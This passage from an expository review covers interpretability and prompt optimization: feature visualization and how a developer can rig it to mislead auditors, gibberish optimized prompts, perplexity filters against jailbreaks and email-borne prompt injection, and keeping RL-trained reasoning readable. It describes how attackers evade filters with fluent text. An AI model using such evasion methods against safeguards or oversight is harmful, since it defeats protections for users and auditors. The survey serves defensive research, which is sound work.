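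The scores also depended on an easy test, in which the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When the researchers repeated the experiment on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy dropped sharply with photographic references and fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures. People seem to learn little about what activates a unit fairly strongly from an image of what activates it most.

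Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The minimally activating references had let them rule out an answer without understanding the unit. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and this transformer 80%, but subtracting these baselines puts the transformer ahead. Comparisons between networks are therefore less reliable than they looked. The advantage of photographs within one network is better supported, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed no minimally activating images.

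Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. One group of participants clicked where they thought a feature would respond in a new photograph, and another described the feature in words. Everyone saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of the regions that activated the feature. The features came from sparse autoencoders. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were conventional classifiers, and four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections of images.

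On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger conventional classifier scored 86. The four foundation models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80, and their features were also harder to describe. Colin and colleagues conclude that this gap does not result from greater capability, because interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any benchmark. Six networks are too few to establish that, especially since every estimated correlation between interpretability and classification or segmentation performance was negative. Features that responded to small, well-defined regions were much easier to understand, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, was among the best of the foundation models.

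The people who described features also rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on the clicking task and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. A clear-looking explanation can evidently make people feel they understand a feature when they don't.

### Pictures unconnected to behaviour

All these experiments used networks whose developers had no reason to mislead anyone. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked what a dishonest developer could do. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They showed this was possible by altering trained networks to process photographs and synthetic pictures differently.

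In GoogLeNet, visualizations of the altered output units showed other classes, or even the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, all 512 units of one layer produced nearly identical pictures, and accuracy did not change. The manipulation requires control over the network, and Geirhos and colleagues did not know whether anyone would attempt it in practice. They still advise against relying on these pictures in outside audits, because a company controls the model that a regulator inspects.

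The researchers then checked an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a picture made for the "cat" output explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before that output as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they measured how well the activations caused by the picture correlated with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of one class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

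Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images, which may be too strong. A picture that isolates the ears from the rest of the cat should differ from a photograph at many units, even if it shows the ears accurately. But the differences extended to middle layers, which respond to parts of objects and where a good picture should resemble a photograph. Passing the check would not prove much either. VITAL, the method Görgün and colleagues developed, would probably score well partly because it optimizes for something close to what the check measures.

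### What a maximum can guarantee

Even a perfect picture of a unit's maximum leaves most of its behaviour open. Take an image with two pixels, p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two units:

f₁ = 0.9p + 0.1q  f₂ = 0.1p + 0.9q

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. But on an image with p white and q black, f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1.

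Geirhos and colleagues generalize this. They assume a viewer who knows the exact images that maximize and minimize a unit, along with the two activations, and who wants to predict the activation f(x) for a new image x. Guessing halfway between the extremes is never wrong by more than half the range:

error ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

For an arbitrary neural network, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. Whatever rule the viewer uses, there is another network with the same two pictures for which the rule does no better than the halfway guess at some image. What the viewer can infer depends on what else they know about the unit:

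| What the viewer already knows about the unit | Can they predict f(x), even roughly? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network trained to minimize its error | No | No |
| It is monotonic, convex or built from linear pieces | No | No |
| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
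| It is linear in two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

These results rule out a general guarantee by showing that the pictures can be misleading for some networks, but they don't establish how often this happens in trained networks. People in the experiments predicted activations better than chance, so real units are more regular than the worst case. The proofs also assume that the viewer has only the two extreme images, and a researcher can usually obtain more.

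### Experiments, diverse pictures and photographs

A researcher can get more from the picture by treating it as a source of hypotheses. If it suggests that a unit detects dogs' ears, the researcher can cover the ears in some photographs and other parts in others, then compare the activations. If the picture is wrong, the researcher loses time on an experiment but doesn't form a false belief. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations for exploration and other methods for confirmation. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise requires explanations that people can test in controlled experiments. In the covered-photograph study of 2021, accuracy was 67% with pictures and 60% without, which suggests that a researcher should expect to discard many of the hypotheses.

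A second suggestion is to generate several pictures of the same unit, with a reward for differences between them. *Feature Visualization* gives an example in which a single picture suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Diverse pictures, some without eyes, suggested that it detected fur texture, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon with the colour and texture of fur. But rewarding differences can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes. Borowski and colleagues tested part of this idea. People were right 64% of the time when they saw one synthetic picture, and 72% when they saw nine along with nine that minimally activated the unit. Because both the number and the kind of pictures changed, the comparison doesn't show how much diversity itself helped.

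Researchers have tested the third suggestion, showing synthetic pictures together with photographs, more directly. In the 2021 study, a group that saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. Pairing may still help to expose a bad picture. In the altered GoogLeNet, a unit for feathers that displayed the Mona Lisa would still have had feathers in its top photographs. But Geirhos and colleagues note that a developer can manipulate the photographs as well. Photographs can also mislead without manipulation, according to Zhou and colleagues. When researchers collect every photograph that activates a feature above some threshold, most may be only just above it, and a slightly different threshold can make the feature appear to mean something else.

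Recent work mostly uses the pictures alongside other evidence. *SALVE* (2025) combines pictures of the features that dominate a class with direct editing of those features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the pictures to inspect concept activation vectors, directions in a network's activity that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse". For the six concepts it illustrates, the synthetic images matched the patterns in the most typical photographs. Carloni used activation maximization to look for misleading shortcuts that classifiers of ordinary photographs had learned.

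In neuroscience, researchers sometimes already know roughly what the picture should show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain activity, including activity in a region that responds to faces. The optimized image activated the model's version of that region about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. According to the paper, this means only that the search found a pattern that the model responds to more strongly than it does to photographs, not that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

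## Why do optimized prompts turn into gibberish, and what does fluency cost?

Researchers also search for the text that most activates a neuron in a language model, or for a prompt (the text a user or developer gives the model) that makes it do a task well. As with images, the highest-scoring results are often unreadable, and researchers have tried to fix this by penalizing unreadable text. But a search cannot change text in tiny steps, as it can with pixels, and how much the penalties lower the score has varied widely between experiments.

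### Searching by swapping tokens

Unlike pixels, tokens can't change in small steps, because no token lies between "dog" and "canine". The model represents each token as a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and a search could adjust those numbers freely. But the result usually falls between real tokens, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of what the search gained.

Many methods therefore change one token at a time and use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. They represent the token at each position as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient g of the score then has one entry per token, and the estimated effect of replacing token u with token v is

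change in score ≈ g(v) − g(u)

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible swap, about 600,000 of them for a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000. The program picks some promising swaps, runs the model on each altered prompt, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

It has to test the swaps because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how rough the estimates are on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the gradient's shortlist, although the biggest gains came disproportionately from near the top. Runs that began from the same prompt also ended, by chance, at quite different activations, with a median spread equal to 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of text. A poor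 result from one run is therefore weak evidence that no better prompt exists.

### How rare predictable text is

With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ possible strings of 12 tokens. Perplexity limits how many of them a model can find predictable. If a string of n tokens has a perplexity of P or less, the model gives it a probability of at least 1/Pⁿ. The probabilities of all the strings add up to 1, so

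number of strings with perplexity P or less ≤ Pⁿ

For P = 400 and n = 12, the limit is about 2 × 10³¹, or fewer than one string in 10²⁵. A perplexity of 400 is a generous standard, since 12-token stretches of the Pile, a large collection of text, typically have a perplexity of about 40, and 400 is roughly two standard deviations above average on a logarithmic scale.

As with images, a search that ignores readability will therefore usually end on something unreadable. But the rarity of readable strings doesn't by itself mean that requiring fluency makes prompts much less effective. There could still be up to 10³¹ predictable strings to choose from, and a typical search tests fewer than 100,000, so the loss in effectiveness depends partly on whether the search can find the best of them.

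### Fluent dreaming

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, studied this cost in a harmless setting. "Dreaming" is another name for feature visualization. For a prompt t and a feature with activation f(t), their search maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λ ln perplexity(t)

This is the same kind of penalized search that researchers use on images, with perplexity in place of roughness. The right λ varies from feature to feature, so the program keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it swaps tokens in copies of all eight, then picks the best candidate for each λ. The result is a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts for which the search found no alternative with both higher activation and lower perplexity. A researcher can then choose how much activation to give up for lower perplexity.

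In one test, researchers searched for prompts that would make the language model Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next token. They scored each prompt by subtracting the highest logit among all other tokens from the logit for "dog", so a positive score means that "dog" is the most likely next token. They banned prompts containing "dog" because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word.

| Perplexity | Score for "dog" | Prompt |
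|---|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 94 | 1.13 | animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your |
| 208 | 3.24 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 6,718 | 4.57 | canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The |
| 18,840 | 4.62 | canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The |

Increasing perplexity from 72 to 208 adds 4.8 to the score, but increasing it further to 18,840 adds only 1.4. Text that is unusual but not wildly improbable can therefore achieve most of the effect.

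Keeping prompts fluent reduced activation much more for some neurons than for others. One neuron in layer 2 reached an activation of 6.71 on a prompt with a perplexity of about 157,000, but only 2.59, or 61% less, on a more predictable prompt with a perplexity of 82. For a neuron in layer 17, a prompt with a perplexity of 94 came within 16% of the highest activation found.

The most informative results came from a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases introducing examples. Over 60 runs, the search found "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", misspellings such as "exmaple", and odd combinations such as "ie example, if". A fluent prompt ending in "so for example" reached an activation of 7.3 with a perplexity of 32, while the highest activation, 10.2, came from a prompt with a perplexity of about 3,500. At a perplexity of around 55, the best prompts activated the neuron by 1 to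 1.5 units more than any text found in 500 million tokens of the Pile. The misspellings and combinations would have been hard to find in ordinary text, and they suggest that the neuron detects several phrases at once. But many unrelated prompts activated it up to about 5, so these results describe only its strongest responses.

The frontier also depends on how good the search is. For this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would push the model's internal state in randomly chosen directions. With no limit on perplexity, the search did better than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text. When its prompts had to stay below a perplexity of about 400, the scan did slightly better.

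### Does the penalty help people?

Thompson and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity and did not test whether people understood the features better. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary token swapping with the same method plus a fluency penalty, using features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Gemma. Stronger penalties lowered the features' activation. Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). The penalty did not significantly change their ratings.

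Prompts with higher activation tended to get higher ratings, even without a penalty (the correlation was 0.645). Prompts that activated a feature more than any text in the reference collection mostly showed a clear pattern, although they were not fluent. Noise images don't behave this way, probably because a pixel, unlike a token, isn't readable on its own. If a feature responds to the word "little", a prompt that strongly activates it will probably contain that word, and a person can spot it in the middle of nonsense.

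The raters had an easier job than a researcher facing an unknown feature, because they also saw a written explanation and real examples. ADAPT, the stronger search method the paper introduces, received significantly better ratings than either version of token swapping. It also includes a fluency penalty, but applies it mainly in later rounds, so the improvement probably comes more from the better search than from the penalty.

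### Gibberish that works on ordinary tasks

People don't need to understand a prompt for it to get a task done. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network that writes short prompts for another model. On seven classification tasks with RoBERTa-large, an early language model, the network's five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts. The network learned from 16 labelled examples per category, which accounts for some of the lead. Prompts that simply included labelled examples averaged 72.2%.

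Many of the winning prompts were gibberish, but some contained words that made sense for the task, such as "absolutely" and "downright" for judging whether a film review was positive. Using only "Absolutely" as the prompt gave 91.7% accuracy on that task, compared with 92.5% for the learned prompts and 82.8% for the hand-written one, so most of the gain was available from one ordinary word that people had not thought to try.

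Deng and colleagues also measured how requiring fluent prompts affected performance. The task was to rewrite negative customer reviews as positive ones and vice versa, and the score combined preserved content, correct sentiment and grammatical output. When they restricted the search to tokens that GPT-2, another early model, ranked among its 20 most likely continuations, the prompts' perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, and the score fell from 61.4 to about 47.

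That looks like a heavy price, but the best of three hand-written prompts scored 62.3. A readable prompt as good as the gibberish therefore existed, and the restricted search missed it. The search had only five tokens to work with, while the hand-written prompt was two full sentences. Much of the apparent cost of fluency came from combining it with a very short length limit. (The other two hand-written prompts scored 50.5 and 47.4, so people could not reliably find good wording either.)

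Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, tested whether gibberish can stand in for a particular instruction. They had the model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses d to an ordinary prompt p\*, then searched for another prompt p that would make those responses as likely as possible. The remaining difference between the two prompts is the KL divergence

D = average of [ ln P(d | p\*) − ln P(d | p) ]

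which is zero when they produce exactly the same distribution of responses. For comparison, GPT-4 read the responses and guessed the prompt. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. The search produced a string in which "of stars" is about the only readable part, with a divergence of 4.4.

Over 100 prompts, the unreadable version was closer to the original than GPT-4's version in 92% of cases, and closer than the result of a fluency-penalized search in 70%. Limiting the search to tokens found in English text removed strange characters without significantly affecting the match, but it did not produce normal sentences. GPT-4 could not test and revise its guesses, while the search started from one of them and improved it over many rounds. The original prompt is also readable and has zero divergence from itself,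 so the experiment shows that gibberish can convey an instruction but not that it does so better than the best readable wording.

The unreadable prompts also worked on models that were not used in the search. For 13 of the 14 models tested, GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to more than half of the responses. Replacing one token with a blank usually changed the responses more for the unreadable prompt than for the original, so the odd tokens were not just filler.

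In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to whole passages. They searched for garbled strings that two models could translate back into the original text, then asked other models plain-English questions about those strings. The search started from the "shuffled" text in the table, which has the original words out of order and special characters added.

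| Average accuracy of models not used in the search | Original text | Garbled text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented entities | 98% | 80% | 54% |
| Simple arithmetic problems | 88% | 54% | 27% |

Models could use the garbled text from the search much more easily than shuffled text, but it was still clearly worse than normal English. It did better as training data. The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) three models on 1,000 instructions, either in English or garbled, paired with good answers. A judge model rated the answers of the models trained on garbled instructions better 47% to 52% of the time, close to a tie. Across a broad set of test questions, those models scored at most 1.2 percentage points lower than the ones trained on English.

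Both kinds of training data used the same readable answers, and models can learn a lot from answers alone. With the instructions left blank, one of the three models came within 2.3 points of normal training, although the largest lost almost 13. The strings also kept some of the original words, which affected the models' processing more than the other tokens did. Banning those words made the results much worse. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models pick out relevant words and infer how they fit together.

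People now have little reason to use gibberish prompts for everyday work. Early models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 were not trained to follow instructions, so a plain request had no special advantage. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls the goal of replacing hand-written prompts with machine-made ones "somewhat obsolete", because newer models respond so well to natural language.

### Readable prompts that misdescribe what they do

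Readable prompts could work as well as gibberish ones even on an early model. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) added a fluency term to a prompt search for GPT-2 and tested it on three classification tasks.

| Task | No prompt | Gibberish prompt | A more fluent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.5% | 87.6% (perplexity above 1,000,000) | 87.5% (perplexity 13) |
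| Product reviews | 75.8% | 82.2% (perplexity above 1,000,000) | 83.1% (perplexity 5) |
| News topics | 49.7% | 69.3% (perplexity above 100,000) | 69.2% (perplexity 10) |

Requiring fluency caused essentially no loss of accuracy here. In a separate test with ten-token prompts, a weak fluency term raised accuracy on all three tasks, from 75% to 86% for product reviews. But those prompts still had perplexities of roughly 20,000 to 35,000, so the gain did not come from readable text. The term may have steered the search away from poor solutions, though it did not do so in the experiments on Gemma.

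The fluent prompts are legible, but their wording doesn't explain why they work. The one for film reviews in the table is *Kubrick, "The Shining*, and another good one is "disappointing" followed by line breaks and a quotation mark. None of the prompts that Shi and colleagues found described the task. The good ones were on the right topic, and they also corrected a bias in GPT-2, which is more likely to give some answer words than others regardless of the review. A negative word in the prompt, for example, can offset a bias towards "positive". Across all the prompts, accuracy tended to be higher when the answers were more evenly balanced (correlations of 0.43 to 0.75). Someone who read "disappointing" as an instruction or an opinion would misunderstand its effect.

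*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) found a more extreme mismatch in continuous prompts, which are made of freely adjustable embeddings instead of real tokens. A natural way to read such a prompt is to replace each embedding with the nearest word. The researchers looked for prompts that solved one task but, when read this way, produced a text they had chosen, either one of 32 instructions for other tasks or one of 30 random sentences.

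They succeeded on all five classification tasks they tried. For film reviews, accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.4% for prompts whose wording was unconstrained, and the prompt's words scored 98.1 out of 100 for overlap with the chosen text. On the hardest task, classifying questions by the kind of answer they need, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.0% and the overlap score was 86.1. A prompt that classifies sentiment could therefore read as an instruction to do something else, and such mismatches were easier to produce with larger models.

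The translation into words fails here because many different embeddings have the same nearest word, and the translation discards the exact numbers the model responds to. An auditor could expose the mismatch by typing the words into the model and checking whether it behaves the same way. That check would not help with the *Shining* prompt, which already consists of real tokens. To explain that prompt, the researchers had to measure how it shifted the model's answers.

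### Predictable to a model, meaningless to a person

Perplexity misses some of what makes text readable because it averages over tokens. Suppose that in a 12-token string, 11 tokens each have a surprise (the negative logarithm of their probability) of 1, and one token has a surprise of 12. The average is 23/12, which gives a perplexity of only 6.8. A search can therefore include a nonsensical token that serves its objective and still keep perplexity low by surrounding it with very predictable tokens.

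A string can also be predictable throughout and still mean little to a person. One prompt from the fluent dreaming experiments, "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m", has a perplexity of 29, lower than typical text of that length. It looks like a line from an internet forum, but it gives little idea of what the neuron responds to. In later work on testing models' safeguards, Thompson and Sklar (2024) also found that text a model rates as fluent can look unnatural to people.

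Perplexity also depends on which model calculates it. Thompson and colleagues found that using larger models to score fluency led to prompts that people could understand better. But the score still measures predictability, not whether the text explains anything. It can also penalize text that people read easily. A model gives a misspelling such as "exmaple" a low probability, but that misspelling was one of the clearest clues to what the "example" neuron detects.

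## What does a perplexity filter catch, and what does it miss?

The gibberish that makes optimized prompts hard to interpret also makes them easy to notice. This helps defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, because the same kind of search can produce them. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how unpredictable a prompt is, called its perplexity, and refuses the prompt if that exceeds a threshold. The filter thus imposes a fluency penalty on an attacker's search, like the one researchers add to their own searches when they want readable prompts.

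### Averages and windows

A long prompt can hide a strange passage, because perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and 20 strange ones averaging 9. The average for the whole prompt is

(100 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 120 = 4 nats

This gives a perplexity of e⁴, or about 55, which is unremarkable. With 400 ordinary tokens instead of 100, it would be about 27.

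A windowed filter calculates the perplexity of each short window of text, say ten tokens, and uses the highest value. A window inside the strange passage has a perplexity of about e⁹, or 8,100, however much ordinary text surrounds it.

Windows also create more chances for a false alarm. If 1% of ordinary ten-token windows exceed the threshold, independently of one another, the filter has an 18% chance of refusing a harmless prompt with 20 windows. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher threshold than one that scores whole prompts.

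### Tests on machine-made prompts

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five chat models with six or seven billion weights each. The threshold for whole prompts was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The threshold for windows was the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests. By design, the filter targets only the strange text that an optimizer adds, so a plainly worded harmful request always passes and the model itself has to refuse it.

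The windowed filter caught every machine-made prompt. The plain filter also caught them all, except for 1% on one model, ChatGLM. The researchers then ran both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set.

| Model | Harmless instructions flagged, whole prompt | Harmless instructions flagged, ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11% | 15% |
| Falcon | 3% | 4% |
| Guanaco | 6% | 16% |
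| ChatGLM | 4% | 2% |
| MPT | 8% | 7% |
| Average | 6% | 9% |

Jain and colleagues considered it "untenable" to refuse about one in ten harmless requests. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

The researchers also tested attackers who know about the filter and also optimize for fluency. This search got almost all its prompts past the plain filter but only about 20% past the windowed one, and those prompts worked roughly as well as asking outright. Weighting fluency more heavily made the attack useless. One variant did better, succeeding about half the time and passing the windowed filter about a third of the time. The researchers would have expected an optimizer to defeat such a simple defence quickly in image recognition. They attributed the difference to the weakness of existing methods for optimizing text,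 and warned that these methods could improve.

As in the customer-review experiment, a failed search is weak evidence that no effective readable prompt exists. People were writing readable jailbreaks by hand in 2023. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to score 79 of these, along with 1,407 machine-made attacks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts.

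Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas the attacks were long because each contained a full request plus extra text. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. On prompts it had not seen, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks, and according to the paper it also solved the false alarm problem. The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

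### Who gets refused by mistake

A single odd token raises perplexity much more in a short message than in a long one. If one token adds 10 nats of surprise to a five-token message, the average rises by 2 nats and the perplexity is multiplied by 7.4. In a 100-token prompt, the same token raises perplexity by only about 10%. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a harmless example, also scored with GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would therefore block the last sentence because of one extra letter.

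In Alon and Kamfonas's data, high perplexity scores among ordinary prompts came especially from short messages containing foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. False alarms therefore fall mainly on groups such as programmers and people who don't write in English, so the average false alarm rate can look acceptable even when some users find the system nearly unusable.

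The threshold has a large effect on the number of false alarms. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a software library that developers place between users and a model, describes a check on the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. The default threshold is about 1,846, the second-lowest perplexity among 50 machine-made attacks. The check catches 49 of these attacks, but this is not an independent result because the same attacks determined the threshold. It flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts, although NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on code and languages other than English.

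If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the filter catches every attack, a false-alarm rate of 8.9% (the average for Jain's windowed filter) means about 890 harmless refusals for each attack stopped. NVIDIA's rate of 0.04% means about four. The two filters used different models and test prompts, but much of the gap probably comes from their thresholds. Jain and colleagues set theirs just high enough to let plain requests through, while NVIDIA's is about as high as it can be without missing known attacks. The higher threshold inconveniences far fewer people but gives attackers more freedom, because text with a perplexity of 1,800 passes and can still be very strange. Some of a strict filter's false alarms therefore result from making it harder to evade.

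### Instructions planted in emails

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI assistant will read, such as an email to its user, hoping that the assistant will follow them and, for example, send the attacker private data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tested defences against this on its Gemini models. One defence, a perplexity filter, scored only the text that the assistant had retrieved.

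The filter detected 75% of attacks that people cannot read on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms, and 68% on Gemini 1.5 Pro with false alarms on 1% of harmless emails. When the researchers developed the attacks on a different model before trying them on Pro, it detected 90% with 0.6% false alarms. They also compared window sizes, and 20 tokens worked best, detecting 81% of attacks with no false alarms and 90.5% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. These detection rates are lower than the near-perfect ones from 2023, perhaps because Google capped the false-alarm rate at 1% and accepted whatever detection rate resulted.

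The harmless examples were all emails, so the rates are weak evidence about other kinds of text. The Google team warned that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false alarms. A single threshold and window size may not suit every topic.

They expected the filter to work only against attacks that people cannot read. On Gemini 2.0, they set it to flag 1% of harmless text, a rate they considered high, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A filter's overall protection therefore depends on how many attackers use unreadable text, and attackers can switch to readable text.

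### When attacks look like ordinary text

The perplexity of later attacks often overlaps with that of ordinary text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that a filter flagged none of 100 such prompts at any of five thresholds.

Even so, a filter rules out almost all the strings an attacker could otherwise try. By the same count as for 12-token prompts, at most one in 10³⁴ strings of 20 tokens can have a perplexity of 1,000 or less. But that leaves up to 10⁶⁰ strings, far more than anyone could search, and the filter can't guarantee that all of them will fail. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes perplexity as a constraint that attacks now have to satisfy in practice.

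A defender has to detect the remaining attacks by what they mean or what they are trying to achieve. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten kinds of jailbreak against several filters, most of them language models that judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Nearly every kind could be detected by at least one filter. That is a generous standard, because a developer has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will come, and running all of them would combine their false alarms. The researchers concluded that the filters still needed a better balance between catching attacks and leaving harmless requests alone.

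Google had a similar experience with a classifier that looked for injected instructions. It detected 64% to 98% of the attacks developed directly against the two Gemini 1.5 models, but it also flagged many harmless emails. These emails were spam, which made the task harder. The attacker's text may also manipulate such a classifier, because the classifier reads it.

The strongest defence in Google's tests used a separate model to check whether the assistant's next action made sense given the user's request. The model received only the request and the planned action, not the retrieved text. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant is about to send an email, something is wrong, however natural the retrieved text looks. This check works less well when the attacker's goal is close to the user's request.

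OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Detecting such an attack from its text alone is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also tries to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. For instance, if its assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the system may show the user that information and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer.

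### Losing the warning sign

A defender who refuses every strange prompt gives attackers a reason to stop writing them, and loses an easy warning sign. This loss is probably smaller than it sounds, because attackers already had readable jailbreaks in 2023 and a warning sign is useful only if someone acts on it. Flagging strange prompts for closer inspection, as Jain and colleagues suggested, might preserve the sign for longer than refusing them, because attackers would learn less about what gave them away.

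The number of attacks a filter catches is a poor measure of its value. Even if every attacker has switched to fluent text and all the filter's alarms are false, removing it would make unreadable, automatically generated attacks practical again. Shi and colleagues at Google note that the filter may need no extra computation, because a model calculates the relevant probabilities anyway, and a high threshold keeps false alarms rare.

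A low score, however, may not be evidence that a prompt is safe. If all attacks and 99.96% of harmless prompts score below the threshold, a prompt that passes the filter is practically as likely to be an attack as it was before.

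## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning readable?

Reinforcement learning can push a model's written reasoning away from ordinary language, much as a search for effective prompts can. The reasoning starts out readable because the model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers then usually train it on well-written example answers, mostly in one language, which strengthens this tendency. If they next reward only correct final answers, almost nothing in that stage of training favours readable reasoning.

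*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training of this kind for a model called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Training then made an attempt with reward r more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)

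If all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 are correct, each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct attempt gets +1.73 whether it is in clear English or a jumble of languages, and training reinforces all its tokens.

A penalty on KL divergence from a reference copy did discourage the model from moving away from its earlier behavior. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. Small changes could therefore accumulate over the 10,400 steps of training.

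Reasoning can become unreadable under these conditions either because the strange text helps the model find answers or because nothing stops the text from drifting. Preventing the strange text will lower performance if it helps the model, but should have almost no effect if the text has only drifted.

### DeepSeek's language reward

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek first used thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then added a language-consistency reward:

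language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

If 180 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.9, so replacing the other 20 would gain only 0.1. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, an occasional foreign term costs little, but a correct solution entirely in the wrong language earns no more than a wrong one entirely in the right language. The reward is also a rough proxy for readability, since a string of unrelated English words would get full marks. (It takes no account of what the reasoning says. The next section covers penalties on content.)

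To measure the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a model of seven billion weights both with and without it. The language of the model's reasoning gradually became less consistent without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for readability. The test measures the effect directly, but on a model about a hundredth the size of R1.

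The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full-size model's scores after each stage of training.

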